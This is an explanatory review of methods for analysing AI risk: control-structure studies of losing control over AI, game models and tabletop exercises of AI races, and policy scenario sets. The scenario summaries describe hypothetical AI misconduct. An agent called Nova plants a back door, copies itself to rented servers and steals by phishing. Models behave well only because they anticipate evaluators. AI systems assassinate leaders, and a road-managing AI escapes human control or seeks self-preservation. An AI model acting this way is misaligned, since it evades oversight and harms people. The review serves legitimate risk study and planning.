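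Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe a model that US healthcare providers used to decide which high-risk patients should receive extra care. The model used the cost of a patient's treatment to measure how ill the patient was. Because of structural inequalities, Black patients spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure concealed it. The usual feedback, checking predicted costs against actual costs, would not have revealed the problem, since a model can predict costs accurately and still misjudge illness.

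People can also discount the warnings they receive. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, killed or injured several patients in the 1980s. Kroll and colleagues attribute the slow response to overconfidence in the machine's design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators, who ignored or played down the incidents.

### Loss of control in a single loop

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied this approach to the concern that people will lose control of advanced AI. (This is Steve Barrett, not the Barrett of the superintelligence fault tree.) They studied the simplest loop, in which a human controller oversees a system that contains an AI. An actuator carries out the controller's decisions, and a sensor returns information to the controller. They asked which features of AI could make control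 fail at each part of the loop.

Barrett and colleagues describe 16 scenarios in detail. Five concern how the controller chooses actions, six the controller's beliefs about the AI, four the AI system, and one the actuator and sensor. By this count, 11 of the 16 start with the human controller, although Barrett and colleagues stress that most scenarios involve several parts.

Many of the controller's problems would be familiar in other industries. In one scenario, managers know they should take a system offline but don't, because the organisation depends on it for revenue or essential services. In another, regulators relax the rules after a period without accidents. Such a period is weak evidence of safety, because even if the chance of an accident is 20% a year, three years will pass without one about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Other scenarios are more specific to AI, such as one in which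 a controller underestimates what a system can do because the tests missed its new abilities.

Barrett and colleagues turned the scenarios into a table of prompts for step four of STPA and tried it on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag planned bombings. Human overseers check samples of the flagged and unflagged chats, and compare the flags with threats they learn of from other sources. The scenarios include overseers who miscalculate the error rate and overseers who come to depend on the agent despite its mistakes.

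The samples of unflagged chats are a poor measuring channel. Suppose one chat in 100,000 concerns a bombing and the agent misses half of these. About one unflagged chat in 200,000 then contains a missed threat, so a sample of 1,000 has only a 0.5% chance of including one. Overseers could check samples for years, find nothing, and still have almost no evidence that the agent works. The information from other sources is more useful, but it depends on someone else discovering the plot.

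The researchers found the table straightforward to apply, but they had written it themselves and did not compare it with other methods. They also left out most of the hierarchy. Regulators and senior managers appear only as the source of the controller's safety rules, which may be missing, vague or out of date. The study is useful to someone who operates an AI system, but it can't show whether a legislature, a regulator and a company would together keep that system under control.

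### An imagined AI that manages the roads

McLean, King and colleagues had earlier modelled a much wider system in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2023). They imagined MILTON, a government-owned general AI that manages road transport in one Australian state in about 2050. MILTON controls self-driving vehicles, road signs and surveillance systems, and a team of technicians monitors it. Its vehicles share the roads with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

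The researchers used a human-factors method called Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork. In a series of workshops, they drew networks of 5 main tasks, 33 actors and 41 kinds of information, partly based on a STAMP control structure of present-day Australian road transport. They then broke the links one at a time, asking what could go wrong if a piece of information was not passed on. For example, if MILTON did not send crash data to vehicle manufacturers, they could not use it to design safer cars.

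This produced 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between actors. The table groups them by type, and a single risk can fall under several types.

| Kind of risk | Between tasks | Between actors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| design | – | 26 | 26 |
| environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON removes itself from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
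| economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Most of the published examples concern the daily running of the roads, such as when drivers don't receive information about road conditions. The examples of lost control occur one level higher, between MILTON and its supervisors. If the supervisors don't know MILTON's plans or the reasons for its decisions, they can't check whether it is following its rules. Fewer examples involve governments. In one, a state government lacks the crash data it needs to change its safety policy.

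The total number of risks is a poor measure of how dangerous MILTON would be, because it depends on how finely the researchers divided the information. The 15 links between tasks produced about nine risks each on average. Merging "traffic status" with "road system status" would probably have lowered the total without making the roads any safer.

McLean and colleagues call the risks' effect on learning a core finding, because MILTON and the road system can't improve without information. But they count 362 of the 363 risks as affecting learning. This result nearly follows from the method, since withholding any information leaves less to learn from.

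The analysis also covers only information that fails to arrive. It would miss the failure in the hospital example, where the developer received an accurate count of corrections on time but misread it. McLean and colleagues also left out interactions that did not involve MILTON, such as those between a government and drivers, so the study can't show how a dispute between two public bodies might weaken oversight.

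Nobody outside the team checked the networks or the risks. The researchers say that no experts on such a system exist because nobody is building one. This is true of MILTON, but traffic controllers and police officers could have checked the parts of the network that already exist. In *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024), much of the same team later assessed an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft run by general AI.

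### Choosing the boundary

Two competent analysts can draw different control structures for the same system. Leveson and Thomas accept that a system is an abstraction the analyst conceives, and they recommend including the parts over which the designers have some control. This is sensible engineering advice, but analysts who follow it could miss the hazard in the hospital example. The developer can't set the nurses' rota, so its analysts might leave the rota outside the system boundary. Analysts at a health ministry would be more likely to include it.

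More detailed instructions can help with part of this problem. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal procedure for the last step, because beginners may get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps. But the procedure works within a diagram, so it won't add a controller that the analyst left out. Several teams could analyse the same AI system separately and compare their diagrams, much as Ritchey compared groups' judgements in morphological analysis. Neither the loss-of-control study nor the road study did this.

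### Hazards without probabilities

STPA lists hazards, scenarios and constraints but does not estimate how likely a loss is. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that failure probabilities only make sense for events that behave randomly, as worn metal parts roughly do. Software with a design error fails every time the relevant conditions occur, and people respond to their circumstances.

They also give an example of a badly wrong estimate. A manufacturer calculated that cells in an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. At the calculated rate, two such events would be expected in 20 million flight hours, equivalent to about 60,000 aircraft flying nonstop for two weeks. The example discredits that estimate, but it is weaker evidence against estimating probabilities at all. A regulator with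 money for one new safeguard still has to decide which scenario matters most. STPA can rank scenarios by the severity of the loss, but this would put an extremely unlikely disaster above a slightly smaller one that happens every year.

Leveson and Thomas, who developed and teach STPA, make the strong claim that in comparisons it found every scenario that older methods found, and many more. But a longer list of scenarios is not necessarily a better guide to what will go wrong. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from other industries and gave STPA their lowest rating, "encouraged", while strongly recommending that companies collect expert forecasts. They also doubt that fault trees are enough on their own, and advise companies to combine several techniques.

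### When paperwork passes for safety

A completed analysis can give false reassurance. Kroll and colleagues warn of risk-reduction "rituals", in which organisations carry out audits or write documents without knowing whether these make anyone safer. The regulator in the hospital example could have a thorough STPA on file that listed hourly checks among its assumptions and was correct when approved, but was wrong a year later.

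Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a formal review of every change to the system. This could have prevented the extra missed patients, but only if managers had recognised that a new rota was a change to the AI system's safeguards. Kroll and colleagues put more weight on the organisation, recommending senior staff responsible for safety, serious reviews after near misses, and incentives for employees who look for faults. These measures make it more likely that someone will question the rota, but they are harder for a regulator to verify than a document.

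### Can people control AI in this sense?

Rollenhagen and Wahlström (2014), in *Safety management*, argue that successful control requires a model of the system, the ability to observe it, the ability to influence it, and a preference about which states are better. Advanced AI could weaken all four. Developers have a limited understanding of how their AI systems work internally. A system may act faster than people can follow, conceal what it is doing, or disobey a command that conflicts with its goals. The people in charge may disagree about what counts as safe.

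Kroll and colleagues think that AI safety researchers exaggerate the novelty of the problem. They see AI as part of an ordinary system of people and organisations that decades of accident research already cover, and they reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. The hospital example supports them, since better staffing rules and reports would have solved the problem however the model worked. Rasmussen also showed that the people in a control structure adapt to its rules, so a controlled process that reacts to its controller is not new.

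The argument is less convincing for a highly capable AI that deliberately hides its aims. Barrett and colleagues note that a chief executive can control an organisation that is collectively far more capable than any one person. But they concede that AI may differ from a human organisation in its speed and the scale at which it could deceive, and leave open whether their framework applies to general AI or superintelligence. They think a control structure could still be useful if it showed designers that nobody could control a planned system and that they should therefore not build it.

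Another limit is that Rasmussen's ladder has no controller above the national government. Barrett and colleagues list systems without a single controller among the cases they have not fully addressed. Leveson and Thomas distinguish the systems theory behind STAMP from complexity theory, which they consider unnecessary even for designing organisations. This is reasonable when someone has designed the organisation and has authority over it, but nobody designed the competition between AI developers in different countries. In a race between these developers, each one's caution may depend less on orders from above than on what it expects its rivals to do.

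## Simulated AI races

AI developers form the lower level of scale, and the industry-wide race they create by reacting to their rivals forms the higher level. Respondents to the 2022 survey rated an arms race as fairly likely, but the survey did not cover how a race would make developers less careful. Researchers have looked for that mechanism with evolutionary game models, which calculate how strategies with fixed payoffs spread through a population, and with tabletop exercises, which observe how people act in the roles of companies and governments.

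### When unsafe development spreads

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a game model because they had little data on the race itself. Two developers each need W rounds of work to reach supremacy in some field of AI. In each round, a developer who plays safe pays a cost c and moves at speed 1, while one who plays unsafe pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1. The two also share a market worth b each round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which the developers split if they tie.

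A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its earnings, and one that plays unsafe half the time runs half that risk. Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means playing safe in the first round and then copying the rival's previous move.

The strategies spread by imitation in a population of 100 players. A player with average payoff f₁ copies another with average payoff f₂ with probability

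1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))),

where β sets how strongly payoffs matter. With β at 0.1, the value behind most of the results, a player copies an equally successful one half the time and one who earns 10 more 73% of the time. Players also switch strategy at random now and then, so no strategy disappears for good.

In a short race, the prize is worth far more per round than the market, so b and c hardly affect payoffs. The table shows each player's average payoff per round as a multiple of B/W, with s = 1.5.

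| Setback risk p | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 1/2 | s(1 − p)/2 | s(1 − p) | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0 |

Both players do better if both are safe when 1/2 > s(1 − p)/2, or p > 1 − 1/s. To find out which strategy spreads, Han and colleagues ask which does better in a population divided equally between the two. A safe player there meets each type half the time, so safety wins when 1/2 + 0 > s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3s). Unsafe development therefore spreads against the players' common interest when

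1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s),

which is between 0.33 and 0.78 for s = 1.5.

Conditional safety has the same threshold as unconditional safety. In many repeated games, players behave well because a rival would copy any bad behaviour. In a short race, copying comes too late to be a deterrent, because a player who is safe in the first round falls half a step behind and can't catch a rival who stays unsafe.

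### What regulation does on each side of the range

For risks between 0.33 and 0.78, Han and colleagues consider regulation essential. Above 0.78, regulation changes little because safe practice spreads without it. Below 0.33, forcing everyone to be safe leaves the developers worse off, because they give up speed to avoid a small risk. With five developers instead of two, the upper limit rises to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who skips safety precautions and wins.

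The kind of regulation also matters. In the model, an unsafe developer caught by inspectors loses its market income for the round. In the standard example, the market is worth 4 a round, while the prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds is worth 100 a round. At a setback risk of 0.6, an unsafe developer racing a safe one averages 61 a round if inspectors never catch it and 60 if they always do. Two safe developers average 51 each, so even with perfect inspection, a developer facing a safe rival earns more by being unsafe.

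Han and colleagues conclude that controlling speed is essential in a short race. Their formula suggests that partial control would not be enough. Cutting the speed advantage from 50% to 10% widens the problem range from 0.33–0.78 to 0.09–0.70, because a developer with even a tiny lead still wins the whole prize.

The payoffs also imply a range of p in which an agreement could hold without enforcement, though the paper doesn't identify it. Against a safe rival, playing unsafe yields s(1 − p), which falls below the 1/2 from playing safe once p exceeds 0.67. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a developer who trusts its rival to be safe does best to be safe too, so a credible promise might be enough. Each developer would gain by breaking that promise if p were between 0.33 and 0.67.

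In a very long race, the prize hardly matters and the advice reverses. With b = 4, c = 1 and no inspections, conditional safety beats unsafe play once p exceeds 0.25, but the players would earn more if they were all unsafe as long as p is below 0.5. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking when p is between 0.25 and 0.5.

This advice, like the lower limit of 0.33 in the short race, depends on whose losses count. The model measures social welfare as the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which a setback wipes out the rival's earnings, and the short-race limits stayed the same because a safe developer who has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. Neither version counts losses to people outside the race. Suppose each setback also caused outsiders a loss of 10 units on the table's scale. Safety would then be better for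 developers and outsiders combined once p exceeded about 0.02, but developers would still cut corners until p reached 0.78. If a setback were a catastrophe, the range of low p in which regulation does no good would nearly disappear.

The lower limit also depends on averaging payoffs per round, which rewards the players for finishing early even if both finish at the same time. If only the size of the prize counted, universal safety would be better at any setback risk above zero, and unsafe play would spread at risks up to 0.67. The lower limit of 0.33 therefore depends on the assumption that society gains from having advanced AI a few years sooner.

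### People in the race

The model assumes that players copy successful strategies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a similar race for money. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Participants played in random pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. A safe choice moved them one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

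Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, on top of small earnings from each round. Only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers preregistered two predictions, and both failed. The first was that people would play safe more often at a maximum of 90% than at 60%. The original model's upper limit falls between these values, at about 66% with the experiment's payoffs if players are either always safe or always unsafe. A population that followed the model closely would therefore be almost entirely unsafe in the 60% group and almost entirely safe in the 90% group. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose unsafe 56% of the time. The second prediction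 was that people's choices among gambles before the race would be related to how often they played unsafe.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose unsafe 64% of the time. One figure caption in the paper reverses the difference between groups, but the table of averages is clear. The difference is weak evidence that people responded to risk, because South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group, and the difference is no longer significant in an analysis that adjusts for participants' backgrounds and the links between paired players.

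After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that people reacted to their opponents. When a participant had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. In an analysis that gives each pair its own baseline, this effect shrinks by more than half and narrowly misses statistical significance. Participants probably still reacted to each other, since randomly paired strangers have no other reason to behave alike, but they may have been reacting to the whole race so far rather than just the last move.

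The effect in the paper's title has less support. After a round in which both players were safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely significant, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out first-round choices. Among participants whose own last move was unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead more likely to play unsafe again.

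The experiment also can't show that competition makes people act less safely, because every participant had a rival, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge. Participants who each developed the technology alone, with the same prize and risks, would have provided the comparison.

They then added a strategy to the model that plays unsafe once and then copies the opponent, because many participants had started unsafe and reacted to their opponents afterwards. Leaving this strategy out of the original model was a serious omission, since one unsafe round is enough to beat a player who is always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, one unsafe round carries a 10% risk of a setback and wins by half a step. The expected payoff is about 99 points, compared with 59 each when both players are always safe. Unconditional safety is therefore not stable in the new model at any of the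 three risk levels.

Fernández Domingos and Han report that the revised model reproduces the pattern across the three groups. However, the best-fitting version has a β of 0.01, which means a player copies someone who earns 50 more points only 62% of the time. When players respond strongly to payoffs, the model predicts almost no unsafe play at 90%, far from the 56% observed. The fit mostly shows that participants' choices were noisy.

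At 90%, the model's only stable strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, this keeps a player half a step behind for the whole race, which is the best position because only winners suffer setbacks in the model. The runner-up in a real race would not be protected from an AI catastrophe, so this part of the model doesn't apply to real races.

### Intelligence Rising

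Losing developers have more options in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise. Researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began it as unstructured role play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) presented an early version as a way to explore plausible futures, find critical decision points and teach people about AI strategy. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total.

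Usually 8 to 12 people play in four teams, two for states and two for technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among the branches of a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which. Teams can invent their own policy actions and can keep their choices secret. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done.

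A facilitator then decides what happens, using judgement, dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and "soft" power. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. Each team has its own victory conditions, but all the teams can lose together.

At least 39 of the games included people working in or training for AI development or governance. The players were not typical of those fields, because most groups heard of the game by word of mouth and five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common.

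Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve recurring patterns. The table gives six of them, with the rules that may help to produce each one.

| Pattern | Example | Rules that may contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread espionage | China infiltrates Alphabet and copies its research | cyber power is a score that teams can build up and use |
| Several teams reach transformative AI at once | companies all build on a published breakthrough | the facilitator can introduce a secret advance as an independent discovery |
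| The runner-up attacks | China and Tencent try to halt Alphabet's project | power scores count towards victory |
| Treaties break down | a company signs a treaty and continues in secret | the facilitator may ask each party privately whether it will defect |
| Governments react late | ministers discuss misinformation while companies automate jobs | companies race ahead unless governments act early |
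| China nationalises companies more easily | the state takes over Baidu | the US team has to pass extra checks |

Players also compete for researchers and computing power, form blocs along national lines and argue over autonomous weapons. Interrupted chip supplies and conflict over Taiwan slow AI development but don't stop it. US elections, which happen every two turns under the rules, often disrupt agreements.

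Some of these patterns are informative even though the rules influenced them. Governments could have acted early but mostly didn't, even though many players knew the subject well. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would outpace passive governments, and a game with slower research or more policy actions per turn might have produced a different pattern. The finding about nationalisation is closer to an assumption, because the facilitators decided that nationalising companies should be harder in the United States.

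No team delayed deploying transformative AI over safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game. Many of the players worried about AI safety in real life, and companies in the game spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was. This is reasonable evidence that people who understand a risk may still take it when a rival is close. But a team near the end of an afternoon's play also has little to lose by gambling and may want to see how the game ends. Teams that paused did so earlier, before reaching the top of the technology tree, and those games tended to go better.

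### How the patterns were recorded

Facilitators filled in an optional form after 17 of the 43 games. For the 2024 paper, the three senior facilitators reread their own forms and each wrote a list of recurring storylines and behaviours. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, then led a session in which they grouped the items and named the groups. The facilitators relied largely on memory for the other 26 games.

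This procedure is better than one person's recollections, but the three lists were not independent, because the facilitators had designed the game together and compared notes for years. They also report most patterns with words such as "often" or "in quite a few games", so a reader can't tell whether the runner-up attacked in 10 games or 30. An observer could have recorded these counts with little effort by answering a few yes-or-no questions during play.

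The facilitators write that running the games made them much more worried about a war over AI. Since they also decided whether attacks succeeded and how far conflicts escalated, their worry is partly a response to their own rulings. They also found that the Chinese government team usually acted more predictably than the American team and took safety at least as seriously. Most players came from Europe and the United States and were less comfortable in Chinese roles, so this finding is better evidence of how they imagine China than of what China would do.

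### Repetition and invention

Han and colleagues' model is easy to rerun with a changed assumption, such as a different speed advantage, to see which assumption produced a result. In the revised version, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated 10,000 races for each pairing that involved a conditional strategy. But the players have only two moves and the payoffs never change, so the model can't produce a treaty, a theft or a war unless a researcher adds it.

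Intelligence Rising has the opposite strengths. Players invented moves such as recruiting researchers through Tencent's video games, and no single person controls the plot the way the writer of a scenario set does. But the game has no control group. If a new inspection rule cut the share of treaties that someone breaks from 80% to 40%, researchers would need about 23 games with the rule and 23 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That total is more than the facilitators ran in four years, and only a few of their games had a treaty to break.

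One way to combine the methods is to model a move that players invented. In the game, players repeatedly steal their rivals' progress, which the original model doesn't allow. Suppose a safe developer who is losing has a 50% chance of stealing the leader's system, after which the two share the prize and face the same setback risk. With s = 1.5, the upper limit for unsafe play falls from 0.78 to 0.67, because cutting corners to gain a lead is less worthwhile when rivals can steal it.

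Theft had a very different effect in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' game. When a team stole research late in the game, the balance between the blocs changed suddenly, often leading to conflict. This can't happen in the model because its players can't attack each other. The game can't show how much theft discouraged racing in the first place, because players could steal in every version.

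## Scenario sets written for policymakers

A game like Intelligence Rising reaches about a dozen players at a time, so governments that want many departments to plan for the same futures use written scenarios instead. The writer of a scenario can include the workers, hackers and voters whom the race models leave out, but also decides everything that happens to them.

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote *Advanced AI* mainly for policymakers. It presents five scenarios with two endings each. The web version, *The future of AI*, gives four assumptions for each scenario and then tells the story in dated stages from mid-2025. The companies are invented. FrontierAI is the American leader, OmniAI is an American company with a tradition of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and UnboundAI is their main Chinese rival.

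### Five scenarios and ten endings

In Plateau, developers run out of good training text, AI agents lose track of long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly and investors lose patience. Early in 2027, FrontierAI gambles on a training run with five times the computing power used for any public model. In the ending A bright winter, the run disappoints and AI shares collapse, but people go on using cheap, modest tools. In Decentralised mayhem, the run succeeds, and OmniAI soon gives away a comparable agent with built-in safeguards. Outsiders break the safeguards by December 2027, and hackers use the agent to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. This ending contradicts two of the scenario's assumptions, since capability hasn't levelled off and the new agents work reliably on long tasks.

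*Big AI* assumes that agents are very useful but need supervision, that the United States controls the best chips, that open models face tighter limits and that only the largest companies can afford to compete. After a wave of deepfakes, some targeting the US President, Washington restricts open models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual calculations). In *The agent economy*, a European company builds a competitive model, so Europeans have an alternative to American suppliers. In *Silicon blackmail*, the US order also claims to apply abroad, and no European model catches up. The American firms threaten to leave unless Brussels weakens its rules, and start suspending services when it refuses.

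Diplomacy assumes that AI speeds up its own development, that developers struggle to control it, that one incident brings governments together and that the public demands action. The incident comes in late 2027, when a user tells FrontierAI's new personal agent, Nova, to make quick profits from cryptocurrency. Nova finds a back door it had put in the company's systems earlier, copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mainly by phishing and draining digital wallets, before the company and US Cyber Command shut it down.

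Governments respond by jointly funding safety research. In early 2029 EthosAI, the most cautious American developer, announces that it can't make its newest model safe to release, partly because its filters catch only 95% of attempts to get round the safeguards. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, someone who tries 14 times has a 51% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51).

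The United States and China then agree to stop releasing more capable models but keep developing them internally. In Licensed utopia, researchers learn to detect deception inside a model, and a treaty allows a few licensed companies to go further in return for inspections and a 25% tax. In Unstable pause, new models no longer reason in readable text, and outside researchers can't access the unreleased ones. By 2031 both countries are using them for classified research.

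The Arms race scenario assumes that both powers treat AI as decisive for their security, that the power behind is desperate to catch up, that nobody can verify what anyone else is training, and that governments use the chip supply as a weapon. The United States secretly pools the work of its three leading developers, and China steals FrontierAI's models. In July 2028, China proposes a pause in military AI, linked to its claims on Taiwan. Washington refuses because it can't check compliance. In Hot war, China invades Taiwan, automated command systems retaliate within seconds, and each side strikes the other's data centres. In Multipolar world, China blockades the island instead. A nuclear standoff ends in a truce overseen by outside auditors, and the EU uses its role as an auditor to argue for advanced AI of its own.

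*Take-off* assumes that AI takes over its own development, that vast data centres pay for themselves, that governments back national champions and that competition overrides safety. In 2027 a few researchers at the company FrontierAI suspect that its models behave well only because the models can predict what evaluators want, but executives dismiss the concern. Two years later, terrorists use an open Chinese model to make a virus, which the authorities barely contain. In *The cognitive revolution*, AI systems run a rich and healthy world and still consult people about it. In *Loss of control*, AI systems assassinate political and corporate leaders and build a successor to serve a compromise between their goals, and by 2196 only 220 million people are left.

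### What separates the endings

In three of the five scenarios, the ending depends on a technical fact that no government in the story controls. These facts are whether FrontierAI's training run works, whether researchers find a lie detector, and whether the systems in Take-off have tolerable or hostile goals. Government choices matter more in Big AI and Arms race. A European official could use Silicon blackmail to test a plan for public data centres by asking how long hospitals could keep working if American suppliers left. The two endings of Take-off are harder to use this way because they follow from identical policies. At most, they show that an official who wants to avoid the worse ending has to act before anyone can tell which is coming.

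The five scenarios share a template that other writers could use:

| Part | What the writer settles | Example from Arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | conditions that hold throughout | nobody can verify who is training what |
| Actors | those who can change the course of events | the US and Chinese governments, leading developers, the EU |
| Sequence | dated events, each with a cause | cyber breakthrough (2026), theft of models (2027), refused pause (2028) |
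| Endings | an event after which the futures differ | invasion or blockade |
| Signs to watch for | thresholds that people can observe | both governments launch AI projects worth over $10 billion |

The signs come from definitions that the Centre for Future Generations wrote to sort its scenarios, but they could also serve as warnings. Others include AI that speeds up AI research as a whole at least threefold, and a downloadable model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. Their usefulness depends on who can see them. In Arms race, only 200 people know about the American project at first, so the sign of that scenario would be hidden from everyone else.

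### From 512 combinations to five stories

The centre built the set between August 2024 and April 2025, using a version of general morphological analysis. Its staff listed 25 factors and kept nine that they considered important for decisions and reasonably independent. Each factor has two values, yes or no, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The staff discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types, and revised the results with outside experts.

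The centre gives four rules for discarding combinations:

- A US–China race can't occur without automated AI research.
- If AI research isn't automated, failed alignment is not worth a separate scenario.
- One developer can't have a clear lead while the American lead over China is narrow, unless there is an international agreement.
- Powerful open models always come with large-scale misuse.

By a count from the centre's definitions, these rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The first two rules together leave 5 of the 8 combinations of their three factors, the third leaves 7 of 8, and the fourth leaves 3 of 4. The ninth factor, useful agents, is unrestricted and keeps both values, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2. Group discussion then narrowed the 210 combinations to ten endings. The centre accepts that others might judge plausibility and relevance differently.

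The fourth rule excludes scenarios in which open models are not misused on a large scale. The centre considers these scenarios plausible but left them out because misuse matters more for planning. This sensibly saves readers' time, but it also prevents them from using the set to compare the benefits of open models with their dangers. The centre also seems to have printed the rule backwards, since its notation excludes open models with inadequate guardrails, which are the cases it wanted to keep.

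The third rule has the more serious side effect of removing any future in which a Chinese developer is the clear front-runner, unless there is a treaty. Without a treaty, the rule doesn't allow a clear front-runner alongside a narrow American lead. The centre defines a narrow American lead as the best American developer being less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, and an American developer that is a year behind also meets that definition. None of the five scenarios gives China a clear lead, though planners in Europe might reasonably want one that does.

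The yes-or-no factors also capture little about the order of events. The rule about races treats automated research as a condition for an arms race, but in the story the race begins in 2026 over hacking, well before AI agents dramatically speed up research. The story passes the rule because both factors are "yes" by the end, even though the race leads to automated research.

Özcan and colleagues present the finished scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development, and warn that neither is precisely defined. They had already produced the scenarios from a longer list of factors and use the axes only to describe them, although the result looks like the four-box grid that morphological analysis was supposed to replace.

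### Official sets

The British Government Office for Science had used a similar method earlier. It developed a set of scenarios with more than 70 experts in 2023 and published them in 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, along with research on how the public saw the scenarios. Five uncertainties, each with two extremes, gave 32 combinations. Consistency checks reduced these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

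The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) introduced new scenarios because the world had changed. It kept the earlier uncertainties almost unchanged, but treated job losses separately from AI adoption, since people can use a technology widely without being replaced by it.

The new set has five scenarios for 2030. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off. Pairing scenarios with the same rate of progress is useful because it shows how much other factors matter. In Slow Burn, few organisations adopt AI and security measures contain most of the harm. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable, but many more people use it, job losses are considerable and security measures are less effective. Because several factors differ between these two scenarios, comparing them can't show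 which factor causes the harm.

The office leaves any UK government response out of its scenarios so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. The four scenarios from the OECD (2024) are less suited to testing a safety policy, because the success of safety policy is one of the two axes that define them. The axes are whether global governance prioritises safety and responsibility, and whether it prioritises inclusion and access. One scenario achieves both, two achieve one at the expense of the other, and the worst achieves neither. These scenarios are still useful for discussing what governments should aim for.

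The table compares the main dimensions of the three sets.

| Dimension | Centre for Future Generations | Government Office for Science, 2026 | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | automated research, useful agents | capability | – |
| Who has AI | front-runner, US lead, open models | distribution and model access | inclusion and access |
| Safety | alignment, guardrails against misuse | security | safety and responsibility |
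| Relations between states | rivalry, safety agreement | global cooperation | – |
| Use in society | – | adoption | – |
| Work | – | labour displacement | – |

The first four rows also appear in the 2022 survey behind the four futures. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who write these sets read and advise one another. The Centre for Future Generations cites the British set to support its method, and its advisers included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had just published their own scenario.

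### Households, firms and states

The blank cells in the centre's column help explain why its scenarios give households such a small role. Families argue over dinner, parents worry about careers and teenagers prefer AI companions to friends, but their reactions seldom affect what happens next. The main exceptions are in Diplomacy, where public anger about Nova helps push the President to ask companies to pause, and millions of "AI-refusers" start to influence European policy.

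The centre's longer list of factors included public backlash, job losses and the number of AI users. The centre dropped backlash because it influences other factors, and dropped job losses and the number of users because other factors influence them. The nine remaining factors are therefore more independent, which suits a table of combinations. But accounts of accumulating harm depend on how households and governments affect each other, and with this selection the scenario writers have to improvise those effects.

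Ordinary firms get little more attention. They adopt agents, dismiss staff or get hacked, while a handful of AI developers make nearly all the important business decisions. Among states, the United States and China take the initiative, the EU mostly responds, and poorer countries barely appear. A finance ministry in Nairobi or a hospital trust in Leeds would have to write most of its own scenario. The Government Office for Science expects this, and asks policy teams to use its broad futures as a baseline for more specific ones.

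### AI 2027, a scenario with a score

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, follows one dated path from the AI of that time to automated AI research and very rapid progress. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call it the most detailed public case for the view that more computing power and AI-assisted research could soon lead to AGI. Readers can compare its numbers and dates with events.

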